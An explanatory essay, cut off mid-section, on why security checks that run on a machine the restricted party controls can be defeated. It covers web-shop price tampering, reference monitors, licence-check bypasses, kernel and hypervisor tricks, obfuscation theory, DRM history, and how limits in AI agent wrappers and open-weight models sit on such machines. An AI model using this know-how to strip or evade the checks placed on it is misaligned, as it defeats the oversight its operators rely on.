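# Why client-side enforcement fails in security engineering and what it implies for AI safeguards

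## What is client-side enforcement?

Client-side enforcement means applying a rule on a machine controlled by the person the rule is meant to restrict. Examples include a web page that won't submit a form until every box is filled in, a music file that plays only in one company's player, and a game program that limits how fast a character can run. The website, record label or game operator sets the rule, but the code that applies it runs on the user's computer. Security engineers expect such rules to fail against anyone who wants to get round them. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software design and coding errors maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the practice as "client-side enforcement of server-side security" (*CWE-602*, May 2007).

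Companies that build AI systems limit what those systems do on their own. For example, a system may have to ask a person before it deletes a file, or stop after a fixed number of steps. Some of these limits run on the company's machines and some on the customer's. Whether security engineers' pessimism about client-side enforcement applies to a limit depends on where it runs and who controls that machine.

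### Client, server and trust boundary

In everyday computing, a client is a program that requests something, such as a web page, and a server is a program that answers. In security, the distinction depends on control, meaning the ability to change the software, settings or hardware. The client is the machine or program that the party under a rule controls, wherever it is, and the server is a machine that the party who sets the rule controls. Whoever has control counts as the machine's owner, whether or not they bought it. A cash machine in a corner shop is a server because the bank runs it and the customer can only press its buttons. A rented computer in a distant data centre is a client if the rule restrains the renter, as when a program installed there checks its own licence. The same computer can be both, as when a web shop's machine is the server for rules about what buyers pay and a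 client for rules that a card company imposes on the shop.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) moved towards the same view in version 4.0 of its checklist for testing web applications. G5 Cybersecurity's *Control Objective* reproduces the passage, in which OWASP replaces the term "server-side", which it considers too loaded, with "trusted service layer", meaning any trusted enforcement point, regardless of location. OWASP kept its warning that anyone can bypass a decision made on an untrusted browser or device. An enforcement point is where a program checks a rule and stops the forbidden action. Both the checking and the stopping matter, as a login example will show.

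A trust boundary separates the client from the server. MITRE's *CWE-501* describes a trust boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program treats as trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross the line. For a web shop, the line runs between the buyer's browser and the shop's server, and anything the browser sends is only a claim by the buyer.

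Designers of online games put this more bluntly. "The client is in the hands of the enemy," Raph Koster wrote in *The Laws of Online World Design*. In a blog post, Koster (2008) disclaimed credit for the phrase, which may have come from Kelton Flinn. He added that the hacks described in the post affected only the client, the player's window into the virtual world, and not the world itself. Most players are not enemies, but the operator cannot tell from the server which of them have altered their client, so it has to design for those who have.

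### A shop that gets its price back from the buyer

Suppose a web shop sells a lamp for 100. Its server sends the buyer's browser an order form with the item number, a box for the quantity and a hidden field, which the browser stores but does not display, containing the price. When the buyer submits the form, the browser sends back all three values, and the server multiplies price by quantity and charges the result. An honest buyer of two lamps pays 200. A buyer who changes the hidden price to 1 before submitting the form pays 2, and the shop still ships both lamps. The server detects no error because only the buyer's machine held the rule that a lamp costs 100. The order is complete, the multiplication is correct and the card payment goes through.

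Columbia University's *Example*, a lecture slide, cites a February 2000 alert in which the security company ISS counted at least 11 shopping-cart programs that accepted whatever price the browser sent back in the form. MITRE's *CWE-472* attributes the error to a common assumption among web developers that nobody will tamper with data in a hidden field or a cookie.

In the repaired shop, the order contains only the item number and the quantity. The server looks up the price in its own database, finds 100, and charges 200 for two lamps. The buyer can still change the price shown on their own screen to 1, but the charge will be 200. The buyer should choose the quantity, but the server still needs to check it. Otherwise, an order for −1 lamps could produce a charge of −100, which is a refund for a lamp that nobody returned. MITRE advises developers to accept only values that fit the expected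 range and the rules of the business.

Developers still make this mistake twenty-five years later. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing in a public database of software vulnerabilities, includes a January 2026 record on a website plugin that gave out prizes and let the visitor's browser report which prize it had won. A check on the server can also be flawed. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3530* (2025) describes a shopping-cart plugin that used a security code to detect altered prices. The plugin computed the code from one product field but displayed the product from another, so an attacker could pay for a cheap item and order an expensive one.

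### A login that the client enforces

The flaw in MITRE's example of client-side enforcement is less obvious than in the hidden-price example, because here the server does check the password. A client program asks its user for a name, a password and a new postal address. It sends the name and password to the server in an AUTH command, and the server compares them with its records and reports the result. If the result is "success", the client sends a CHANGE-ADDRESS command with the name and the new address. Otherwise, it prints an error message and stops. When the server receives CHANGE-ADDRESS, it checks that the address is well formed and then updates the record of the user named in the command.

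The server checks the password, but the client decides whether to stop after a failed check. Nothing on the server connects the two commands, so someone who alters the client to never send AUTH can change any customer's address. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* reproduces the entry with the code of both programs, marking the client's "Good" and the server's "Bad". The labels are correct because the client does everything a client should, while the server checks the password without stopping anything and therefore has no enforcement point.

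To fix the program, a developer would have the server record the name used to log in on each open connection and refuse address changes for any other name. Recording only that somebody had logged in would not be enough, because a customer could log in under their own name and change a neighbour's address.

Errors of this kind also occur in operational technology, the equipment that runs power stations, waterworks and similar plants. MITRE cites a 2022 study, OT:ICEFALL, that examined products from ten vendors of this equipment and reported 56 vulnerabilities. Several of the vendors had relied on client-side authentication.

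### What a check needs in order to hold

Computer scientists had a standard for judging such checks long before the web. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, dealt with large computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson and his panel assumed that one of the legitimate users was malicious and could write and run their own programs. To guard against this user, they proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

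Anderson showed how strict the requirements are by applying them to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. However, most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system as a whole did not meet the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

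In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement of constant invocation into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The address server in MITRE's example violates both requirements, and relies on the client to remember the result.

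A check on the client fails the tamper-proof requirement, because the machine's owner can change the code or the data that the code reads. It also fails the requirement of constant invocation, because the shop's server accepts an order in the right format from any program, so a request can bypass the official page. The check is small enough to verify, since testing that a price equals 100 takes one line, but the verification covers only the copy that the shop wrote, not the copy running on the buyer's computer. Anderson also stated two assumptions behind the reference monitor, that the system has positively identified its users and that someone physically protects the machine, the terminals and the lines between them. A client, by definition, is a machine that the rule-setter does not protect in this way. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise wrote that the user and the line to the user's terminal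 are "components to be viewed with suspicion".

The price lookup on the server can meet all three requirements. The buyer cannot edit the shop's database without breaking into it, the code is short, and every order passes through the lookup as long as the shop has only one way of taking orders. A forgotten second route, such as an old order form for telephone sales, would bring the fault back. The version of OWASP's checklist reproduced in Cornucopia's *Access Control Architecture* tells developers never to enforce access controls on the client and to send all requests for protected data through a single, well-vetted mechanism.

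### What client-side checks are still good for

Client-side checks are still worth keeping. MITRE recommends that developers duplicate them on the server, and it gives three uses for the client's copy, though it rates the copy's benefit to the server's security as minimal. The copy gives users quick feedback, such as immediately flagging a missing house number on a form. It saves the server some work on accidental errors, though usually not much. It can also reveal an attack. If the shop's page refuses a quantity of −1 but an order for −1 lamps reaches the server, somebody has probably bypassed the page.

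That last use only works if the check is good enough to stop accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar observation about the unprotected computers of the 1970s, which often had features to prevent mistakes. They wrote that such features may give just enough control that a breach is likely to be deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim they provide any security. The distinction between preventing mistakes and providing security also matters for AI systems, where many of the available limits guard mainly against accidents.

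### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and connects to other software so it can carry out a task in many steps. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete the duplicate photographs in a folder.

A language model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training (billions of them in a large model). To run the model, a computer converts the input text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The weights are stored in an ordinary, though very large, file. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests or to ask before it deletes anything. This training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of French or photograph formats, and doesn't add separate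 code that does the refusing.

Many developers never handle the weights and instead use a provider's API, a network interface to a model that runs on the provider's servers. The developer's program sends the conversation text, a list of available tools and a key that identifies the account, and the servers return the model's output. In the most common design, the program resends the whole conversation with every call. The provider therefore relies on the caller for its record of what the agent has done so far, much as the shop relied on the buyer for the price.

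The wrapper is the software around the model. It builds the prompts, calls the model in a loop, runs the tools and asks the user for approval. A coding assistant or a chat application is largely a wrapper. The deployer is the person or company that builds or runs the wrapper on someone else's model, and the wrapper may run on the deployer's servers or on the user's laptop. Wrappers have their own trust boundaries because they usually put the deployer's instructions in a system prompt, a part of the input that models learn to treat as more authoritative than the rest. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation* lists an April 2026 advisory on OpenClaw, an agent that runs locally under its user's control. Messages from an interface for waking the agent ended up in the system prompt, when the wrapper should have handled them as untrusted events.

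A model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. In the example, it writes a structured request that names a tool for deleting files and the photograph to delete. The wrapper reads the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. Before running the tool, the wrapper can compare the request with a list of permitted actions or show it to the user. If the wrapper contains no tool for deleting files, the request has no effect. Some providers also run certain tools, such as web search, on their own servers and can check those requests there.

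Models also differ in who has the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and everyone else uses the model through an API or a finished product. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download and run, often without the training data or training code, which is why "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". This difference determines who owns the machine the model runs on. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also supply the computer and the wrapper, in which case no part of the agent is a server in the sense defined above.

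## Why can the owner of a machine defeat a check that runs on it?

Suppose a publisher sells an electronic atlas with a licence for one computer and one year. The maps come as an encrypted file, and the atlas program contains the key. In outline, the program does the following:

```
id    = read_network_card_number()
today = read_clock()
if id == LICENSED_ID and today <= EXPIRY_DATE:
    maps = decrypt(MAP_FILE, KEY)
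    show(maps)
else:
    print("No valid licence")
```

The publisher wrote the whole program, but it runs on the customer's computer, and the customer can change any part of that computer. This gives the customer three general ways to see the maps without a valid licence.

### Three ways round a licence check

The customer can change the program. If they replace the condition in the third line with one that is always true, the check no longer blocks them and the rest of the atlas works as before.

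The customer can also leave the program unchanged and falsify the information it reads. The atlas gets the date from the computer's clock and the card number from the card's driver, the software through which the operating system runs the card. If the clock always shows a date within the licence year and the driver always returns the licensed number, the check passes on any computer in any year, even though the atlas is working as its publisher intended.

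Finally, the customer can use a different program to decrypt the file and display the maps without a licence check, because the map file and the key are both on the disc. If the maps came from the publisher's server, a substitute program could request them directly, just as an altered client in MITRE's login example can skip the AUTH command. MITRE also describes an attacker who lets the official client check the values, then changes them before they reach the server.

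The publisher has to block all three ways, because the customer needs only one. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written from the publisher's side by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, sets two conditions for tying a program to one computer. The machine's identifying number must be hard to fake, and the code that checks it must be hard to alter. Game pirates also distinguish between the two failures. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, a proper crack of Denuvo, a protection system for computer games, alters the game's code, while a bypass leaves the game mostly intact and works from outside it.

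Blocking one attack tends to move the customer to another. Suppose the publisher stops trusting the customer's clock and has the atlas fetch the date from the publisher's server, with a digital signature that only the publisher can produce. The customer can't forge the signature, but can record a genuine reply and play it back next year. The publisher then has the atlas include a fresh random number in each request, which the server must sign along with the date. But the atlas normally gets its random numbers from the operating system, which the customer controls, so the customer can make the same number come up again. The customer can also skip all of these steps by going back to the third line and deleting the check.

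### Control from a lower layer

The random number is one case of a general problem. An application such as the atlas runs on an operating system, which runs on the hardware, sometimes with a hypervisor in between. A hypervisor is a program that runs whole operating systems and gives each one a simulated computer. An application can reach the clock, the disc or the network only through the layer below, so whoever controls that layer decides what the application receives.

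Many protected programs use checksums to detect changes to their own code. The program reads its code from memory, computes a number from it and compares the result with the number the original code should give. An attacker can easily disable a single checksum, so designers scatter them through the program. There may be hundreds of blocks of checksum code, each covering part of the program and overlapping with others, so that the attacker has to disable almost all of them at once. A mismatch may cause an obscure failure much later, which makes it hard to find the block responsible.

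Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, defeated this defence without looking for the blocks. A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using tables that the operating system maintains. Many processors store recent translations for instructions separately from those for data. Checksumming depends on both translations of an address leading to the same place. On a machine with an UltraSparc processor, the researchers modified the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that they led to different places. When the processor fetched an instruction from a given address, it got altered code from one page of memory. When the program read the same address to compute a checksum, it got the original code from the next page. Every checksum was correct even though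 the processor was running the altered program, and the program ran at full speed. The researchers achieved the same separation on x86 processors, which most personal computers use, through a different feature of the memory system.

*Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*, a reply to Wurster and colleagues, shows that a program can detect their attack by changing its own code while it runs. The program writes a new instruction to an address and then executes that address. Normally the processor carries out the new instruction, but if the kernel has split the two pages, the new instruction lands on one page and the processor executes the old one from the other. This defence makes the attack more laborious, but the owner still controls the kernel and could in principle have it copy such changes to both pages, at some cost in speed.

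The attack requires full control of the operating system, which customers normally have on their own machines. Wurster and colleagues call this the hostile host model, in which a malicious and intelligent user controls the computer and the program can trust no other software on it, or even the hardware if the user is determined enough. They contrast it with protecting a trusted computer from an untrusted program, which looks easier and has many solutions. In that case the defense can run beneath the program it restrains, as Anderson's reference monitor did.

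A publisher can try to get beneath the customer by moving the check from the application into the operating system, or from there into a chip. The customer can respond by going one layer lower. In 2026, attackers got around Denuvo by using hypervisors, which run beneath Windows. HotHardware's *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* describes these hypervisors as feeding the protection convincing but false answers. Neither side can go lower than the hardware. A chip that the customer can't change, but the publisher or a manufacturer it trusts can, counts as a server even though it is inside the customer's computer.

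### Why encryption does not help

Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers, who lack the key that the sender and recipient use to scramble and unscramble it. In the atlas example, the recipient is the customer, whom the publisher wants to restrain. Even if the cipher is unbreakable, the customer doesn't need to break it, because the program must have the key in usable form when it decrypts the maps.

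Sending the key later or hiding it better changes only where the customer has to look. A key sent from a server after payment still passes through the computer's memory. So do the decrypted maps, which the customer can copy without finding the key. Biddle and colleagues noted that pay-television subscribers could record programmes with a video-capture card costing about $100 and share them.

Keys that many customers share cause further trouble. A satellite broadcaster sends the same signal to everyone, so every subscriber's receiver, possibly in millions of homes, needs the same key. Broadcasters limit the damage by changing the key every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that this may fail if subscribers can pass the keys on quickly, or if people store the encrypted broadcast and wait for the key to arrive. Film studios faced a similar problem with DVD encryption, since every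 player had to be able to decrypt the discs. Biddle and colleagues considered it easier to tie a program to one computer than to protect music or films, because a program that checks its machine only has to resist alteration, while a player for protected films must also keep a secret.

Encryption protects the broadcaster from people who haven't subscribed. A household that pays for sports but not for films can't decrypt the film channels, as long as the film key never reaches its receiver.

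Fully homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without having the key, but it does not solve the publisher's problem. The customer's machine could search the encrypted maps for the shortest road between two towns without ever holding the maps in readable form. However, the answer would be encrypted too, and the customer would need the key to read it. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) calls such a scheme "too secure" for this purpose, because the publisher wants a program that gives readable answers and hides how it arrived at them. The scheme works better when customers encrypt their own data, send it to someone else's computer for processing and keep the key at home.

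### Obfuscation

Obfuscation is the attempt to write such a program. An obfuscator turns a program into another that does the same thing but is hard to understand, for instance by adding useless variables and instructions. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, suggested that a "one-way compiler" might turn a readable program into one nobody could decipher.

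Most commercial obfuscators only try to slow people down until they give up, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014). In a non-technical essay, Barak describes the usual cycle, in which somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, an attacker breaks it, and somebody builds another. He attributes this to the lack of an exact definition of what an obfuscator should achieve. Without one, a designer can only test the program and see whether it breaks. Testing works for ordinary errors because ordinary users behave much like testers, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tried.

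In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proposed that an obfuscated program should be a virtual black box. Whatever someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. Under this definition, the program on the customer's computer should reveal no more than it would on the publisher's server.

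An obfuscator of this kind wouldn't hide anything the program outputs. If a program prints your credit card number whenever someone enters 0, the obfuscated version will too. But if the number appears only in a comment, a good obfuscator should remove every trace of it. Barak gives the example of a program that contains the key to all his email but decrypts only messages about one project. If the program were a virtual black box, he could give it to a colleague before going on holiday, and she could read those messages without being able to extract the key.

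### A program that no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can meet this standard. They proved this by constructing programs for which every method fails. The core of the proof uses two short programs and two random secrets, a and b, each n bits long.

```
C(x):  if x == a: return b
       else:      return 0

D(P):  if P(a) == b: return 1
       else:         return 0
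```

C resembles a password check that returns b when someone enters a. D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs whether the result is b.

Someone who can only use the programs as black boxes can enter strings into C, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being a. They can also submit their own programs to D, but the chance of success is no better, because a submitted program must return the unknown b when given the unknown a. After q attempts, the probability that they have had any answer other than 0 is only about q/2ⁿ. With 128-bit secrets and a trillion attempts, that is about 3 in 10²⁷. For practical purposes, they can't tell C from a dummy program, Z, that always returns 0.

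Someone with the code of both programs can tell C from Z in one step, by running D with C as its input. D runs C on a, gets b and returns 1. With Z in place of C, D returns 0, except in the 1-in-2ⁿ case where b is all zeros. This person doesn't need to understand the code or know either secret. A black-box user can't do this, because D needs a program as its input and this user has only C's answers.

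Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, because scrambled code for C must still turn a into b, and a scrambled D must still run the program it receives and test the result. So the holder of the code can always tell whether the first program is C or Z, which a black-box user can almost never do. The definition of a virtual black box rules out this difference.

D could run forever if given a program that never stops, so Barak and colleagues make it stop after a fixed number of steps. The argument also involves two obfuscated programs, and an obfuscator might still be able to protect one at a time. Barak and colleagues therefore merge C and D into a single program with an extra input bit, which behaves as C when the bit is 0 and as D when it is 1. The holder of the code makes two copies, sets the bit to 0 in one and to 1 in the other, and feeds the first copy to the second.

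This argument is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. For circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, the obfuscated C might be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues solve this with a more elaborate D, which lets its holder test circuits longer than D's input. To do this, they assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption, and if an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way functions would too.

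The complete result is stronger than the sketch. It gives a family of programs whose entire original source code anyone can recover from any working version, in time roughly quadratic in that version's running time, while a black-box user can't recover even one particular bit. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or its output makes occasional mistakes.

### What the theorem leaves open

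The theorem rules out an obfuscator that turns every program into a virtual black box, but it doesn't show that every program is easy to read or that the customer will find the key in the atlas. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived", and few real programs contain a component that tests copies of another component. Cryptographers have since found candidate methods of making virtual black boxes for narrow families of functions, such as checks that a list of conditions all hold. Some programs, such as one that doubles its input, are trivial to protect because a few answers reveal as much as the code does.

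Barak and colleagues also constructed digital signature and encryption schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that signs or encrypts with it. These schemes are artificial too, but because they exist, a designer who hides a key inside a program can't rely on a general guarantee and needs an argument for that particular scheme and program. Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't avoid the problem. Under widely held assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, the counterexample works even for a very limited class of circuits.

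Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Barak illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One program searches for such a pair and returns "true" if it finds one, while another returns "true" for every even number above 2 without searching. If the conjecture is correct, the two programs always give the same outputs, so their obfuscated versions must be indistinguishable. The weaker goal escapes the impossibility proof because it doesn't require an obfuscator to hide what every version of a program reveals.

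At first it was unclear whether indistinguishability obfuscation was useful. Proving that it protects the key in Barak's email program seemed to require an equivalent program that doesn't reveal the key, and anyone who had that program could simply hand it over instead. Goldwasser and Rothblum gave a partial answer, which *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews. They showed that, for efficient obfuscators, indistinguishability is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, so anything that leaks from the obfuscated program would also leak from any equivalent program of similar size. In 2013 Garg and colleagues proposed a candidate construction and an indirect way to use it for selective decryption like that in the email example. Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, later based a construction on four well-studied mathematical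 assumptions, whereas earlier constructions had depended on newly invented objects.

Obfuscated programs have been very large and slow. The only implementation Barak knew of when he wrote his survey turned a circuit of 16 OR gates, each of which combines two bits into one, into 31 gigabytes. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) reported that fairly simple calculations took several days. Researchers have reduced the overheads since then, and PSE, a cryptography group at the Ethereum Foundation, aimed in its 2026 roadmap to obfuscate functions with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of the year. PSE described this as the first practical use beyond functions small enough to write out as a table, since a table for 64 bits would need about 18 billion billion entries. In June 2026, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin conceded that a secure and usable version was still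 out of reach, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

Even a perfect and efficient obfuscator would solve only part of the publisher's problem, because it would hide the program's code but leave the machine's owner free to choose the inputs and keep the outputs. It could make the licence check and the key very hard to find, and so to remove. But the obfuscated atlas would have to show the maps whenever it received the right card number and a date within the licence year, because the original does. A customer could still supply a false date, see the maps, and copy them from the screen.

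### What never reached the machine

The owner of a computer can't extract something that was never on it, however much control they have over the machine. If the publisher keeps the road database on its own server and sends customers only the routes they ask for, a customer who alters the program, fakes the clock or writes a replacement still gets only routes. Customers also can't tamper with computation that runs on the server, such as the price lookup in the repaired web shop. Online games that run the game world on the operator's machines rely on this too. An open-weight model lacks this protection because its developer has sent out the whole file.

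The server's answers still reach the customer, however, and sometimes they are enough to reconstruct what the server holds. If the server applies a secret discount of 15 per cent to every price, one purchase reveals it. Only functions that are hard to learn from queries, like C in the proof, resist this. A customer might also rebuild much of the road database by requesting every possible route, but the server can count the requests and stop answering. No program on the customer's machine can enforce such a limit. A counter inside the atlas, for example, would be stored on the customer's disc, and the customer could set it back to zero.

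## What happened to copy protection and DRM?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts what buyers can do with content they already have. How well it has worked depends as much on how copies spread as on how hard the restrictions are to remove. A customer who removes the licence check from the atlas program may cost its publisher only one sale, but the publisher loses more when that customer passes the altered program to people who could not have altered it themselves.

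### Why one unprotected copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues wrote the best-known account of this problem in 2002. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, including file-sharing networks, copied discs and passwords sent by email. They based their argument on three assumptions: some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, users will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and fast connections link users.

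Only a few people need the skill to break copy protection for unprotected copies to spread widely. Suppose a million people buy a film and one in 100,000 of them can strip its protection. That produces ten unprotected copies. If everyone who has a copy gives it to one new person each day, the number doubles daily and passes a million after 17 days. If the studio makes the protection ten times harder to break, so that only one buyer succeeds, the number passes a million after 20 days, three days later.

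Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" in *DarkNet*, a Princeton CITP blog post on the paper. He thought the paper was well argued but not new, since independent security experts had agreed on its claims for several years. It drew attention partly because it came from Microsoft employees, and Microsoft had previously favoured DRM.

Biddle and colleagues concluded that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if a copy could reach everyone at once, while even weak DRM would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Sharing was slow in the 1980s, when friends handed each other tapes and floppy disks and a copy could take weeks to arrive. By 1998 anyone could search the web for music files, but the files sat on a few central servers, and lawyers' letters soon shut them down. Napster, launched in 1999, left the files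 on its users' computers but kept a central index, which the courts targeted. Its successor Gnutella had no central server or index. Biddle and colleagues still considered it vulnerable, because a small number of users supplied most of the files and their internet addresses were visible. If legal action shut down such networks too, they expected sharing to continue among friends, with popular works passing from group to group through people who belonged to several.

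A protection has the weakness called "break once, break everywhere" if the method that defeats it on one machine defeats it on all the others. If every copy of a digital atlas contains the same key, a customer who finds it can publish a small program that opens every copy. If each copy has its own key and its own arrangement of code, the next customer has to break their own copy from scratch. With the second design, one broken machine exposes only the works on that machine, but the design does nothing about unprotected copies of the maps already in circulation.

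Vendors want renewability, the ability to repair or replace a protection after someone has broken it. Software can download an update, but hardware is harder to renew. Some film and music companies at the time wanted every sound and video card to look for a hidden mark in copyrighted works and refuse to play illicit copies. Biddle and colleagues expected attackers to defeat such cards within days, but buyers expect to keep them for years.

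### DVDs and the discs that followed

Film studios protected DVDs, which went on sale in Japan in late 1996, with an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each player manufacturer received a player key, and every disc carried its own disc key encrypted about 400 times, once with each player key. In October 1999 a small group that included Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a program that saved the film from a DVD as an unencrypted file. The group had obtained a player key from a software player that did not hide it properly.

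CSS was partly renewable. Its licensing body could leave the exposed key off new discs, but then those discs wouldn't work for anyone who used that player. Within weeks, cryptographers showed that the cipher was weak enough for a home computer to work out a disc's key without any player key, so withdrawing keys no longer helped. Nobody could replace the cipher either, because millions of players already in use supported only the old one. Biddle and colleagues used CSS as their example of a scheme that breaks everywhere at once, and noted that the code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts.

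Attackers broke CSS very soon after better compression, larger discs and faster connections had made it practical to share films. Other DRM systems had lasted for months or years, but mostly on content that few people wanted or that was also on sale without protection. Several years without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that a protection is strong.

The studios designed the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, so that their copy protection could be renewed after a break. Both formats appeared in 2006 with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Each player had its own set of keys, and each disc carried a block of data from which only approved players could compute the disc's key. If attackers extracted the keys from one player, the licensing body could make future discs unreadable to that player without affecting the others.

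The scheme worked as designed but did not stop copying. In December 2006 a hacker released a program that could decrypt HD DVD films once someone had found their keys, and in February 2007 another published a single key that worked for all the discs then on sale. The licensing body withdrew the keys of the software players involved, and their honest users had to install an update before they could play new films. Attackers had the replacement key by late May, when the first discs made with it were just reaching shops. Withdrawing keys could protect only new discs, because nobody could rewrite the data block on discs already sold.

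Yet the DVD was a commercial success. Biddle and colleagues, who knew that CSS was weak, wrote that discs protected by it had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. They contrasted it with DivX, a more restrictive rental scheme that failed because customers disliked its terms and price. Broken copy protection did not stop the studios from selling discs that were cheap, convenient and easy to find.

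### Sony BMG and the cost to paying customers

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs with a copy-protection program called XCP. When a customer put one into a Windows computer, XCP installed itself and limited how many copies the customer could make. To stop customers from removing it, XCP altered Windows to hide certain files and running programs. Software that hides things this way is called a rootkit, and intruders use it to conceal themselves on computers they have broken into.

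Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found XCP on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October 2005. XCP hid any file whose name began with a particular string of characters, and within about two weeks virus writers were using it to hide their own programs. Sony BMG then offered an uninstaller through its website. Felten and his student Alex Halderman found that the uninstaller left behind a component that any website could use to run programs on the customer's computer. Sony BMG recalled the discs after customers had bought about two million of them. In a 2007 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, it agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers.

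All of this harm fell on people who had bought the CD. The protection did nothing on a Mac, or on a Windows computer whose owner had turned off automatic installation, so somebody could always copy the songs, and one copy was enough to share them illegally. People who downloaded those copies received plain music files with no hidden software. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that protection would work against the seller. They argued that a plain song bought online is as useful as a pirated copy, but a song in a secure DRM wrapper is strictly less attractive. A vendor would probably earn more from unprotected songs, and should compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. The music industry ended up close to that position. The major record companies gave up protecting CDs, and by 2009 Apple's online store, then the largest seller of downloaded songs, sold its music without DRM.

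### What the law added

Because the locks could be broken, publishers asked for laws against breaking them. The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Its section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person never infringes the copyright. It also prohibits making or distributing tools whose main purpose is to bypass such measures. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, so a company that sells copy protection can go to court without owning any of the works it protects. The act includes exceptions for research and for making programs work together, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years.

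Film studios used the act against DeCSS almost at once, suing the publishers of *2600*, a hackers' magazine that had posted the program. They won in a New York court in August 2000 and on appeal in 2001. The defendants had argued that such a weak cipher did not "effectively" control access, as the act requires. The judge ruled that Section 1201 gives weak measures the same protection as strong ones, because otherwise it would protect only measures that nobody could break.

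DeCSS remained on the internet after the judgment, which did not bind courts abroad. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but the courts acquitted him twice in 2003, holding that he was entitled to watch films he had bought. The act was more effective against companies, which could be found and had money to lose. 321 Studios, an American firm, sold DVD-copying software in shops until a federal court ordered it to stop in 2004, and it closed later that year. The law could thus keep copying tools out of shops and mainstream products, but anyone willing to search online could still find them.

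The DMCA also affected some people who had no interest in piracy. Halderman and Felten noticed the problems with the software on Sony BMG's CDs before Russinovich published, but they delayed their announcement while lawyers advised them on the law, and customers kept installing the software in the meantime. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for security testing of CDs like these.

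### Denuvo, 2014 to 2026

Denuvo is the best recent test of Biddle and colleagues' argument, because for several years it seemed to refute it. An Austrian company of the same name, now owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells the product, which makes a computer game's licence check difficult to alter. It ties the game to the customer's hardware, contacts a server from time to time, and runs parts of the game's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated processor with its own instructions. Anyone trying to remove the check has to work out what those instructions do. Large publishers bought Denuvo to protect the weeks after a game's release, when they make most of their money.

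According to Tom's Hardware, crackers (people who remove copy protection) needed about a month to break Denuvo after its launch in 2014, which was exceptionally long at the time. An improved version held for about a year and a half, until release-day cracks became normal again in 2017. Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation around 2018, which crackers had fully broken by 2019.

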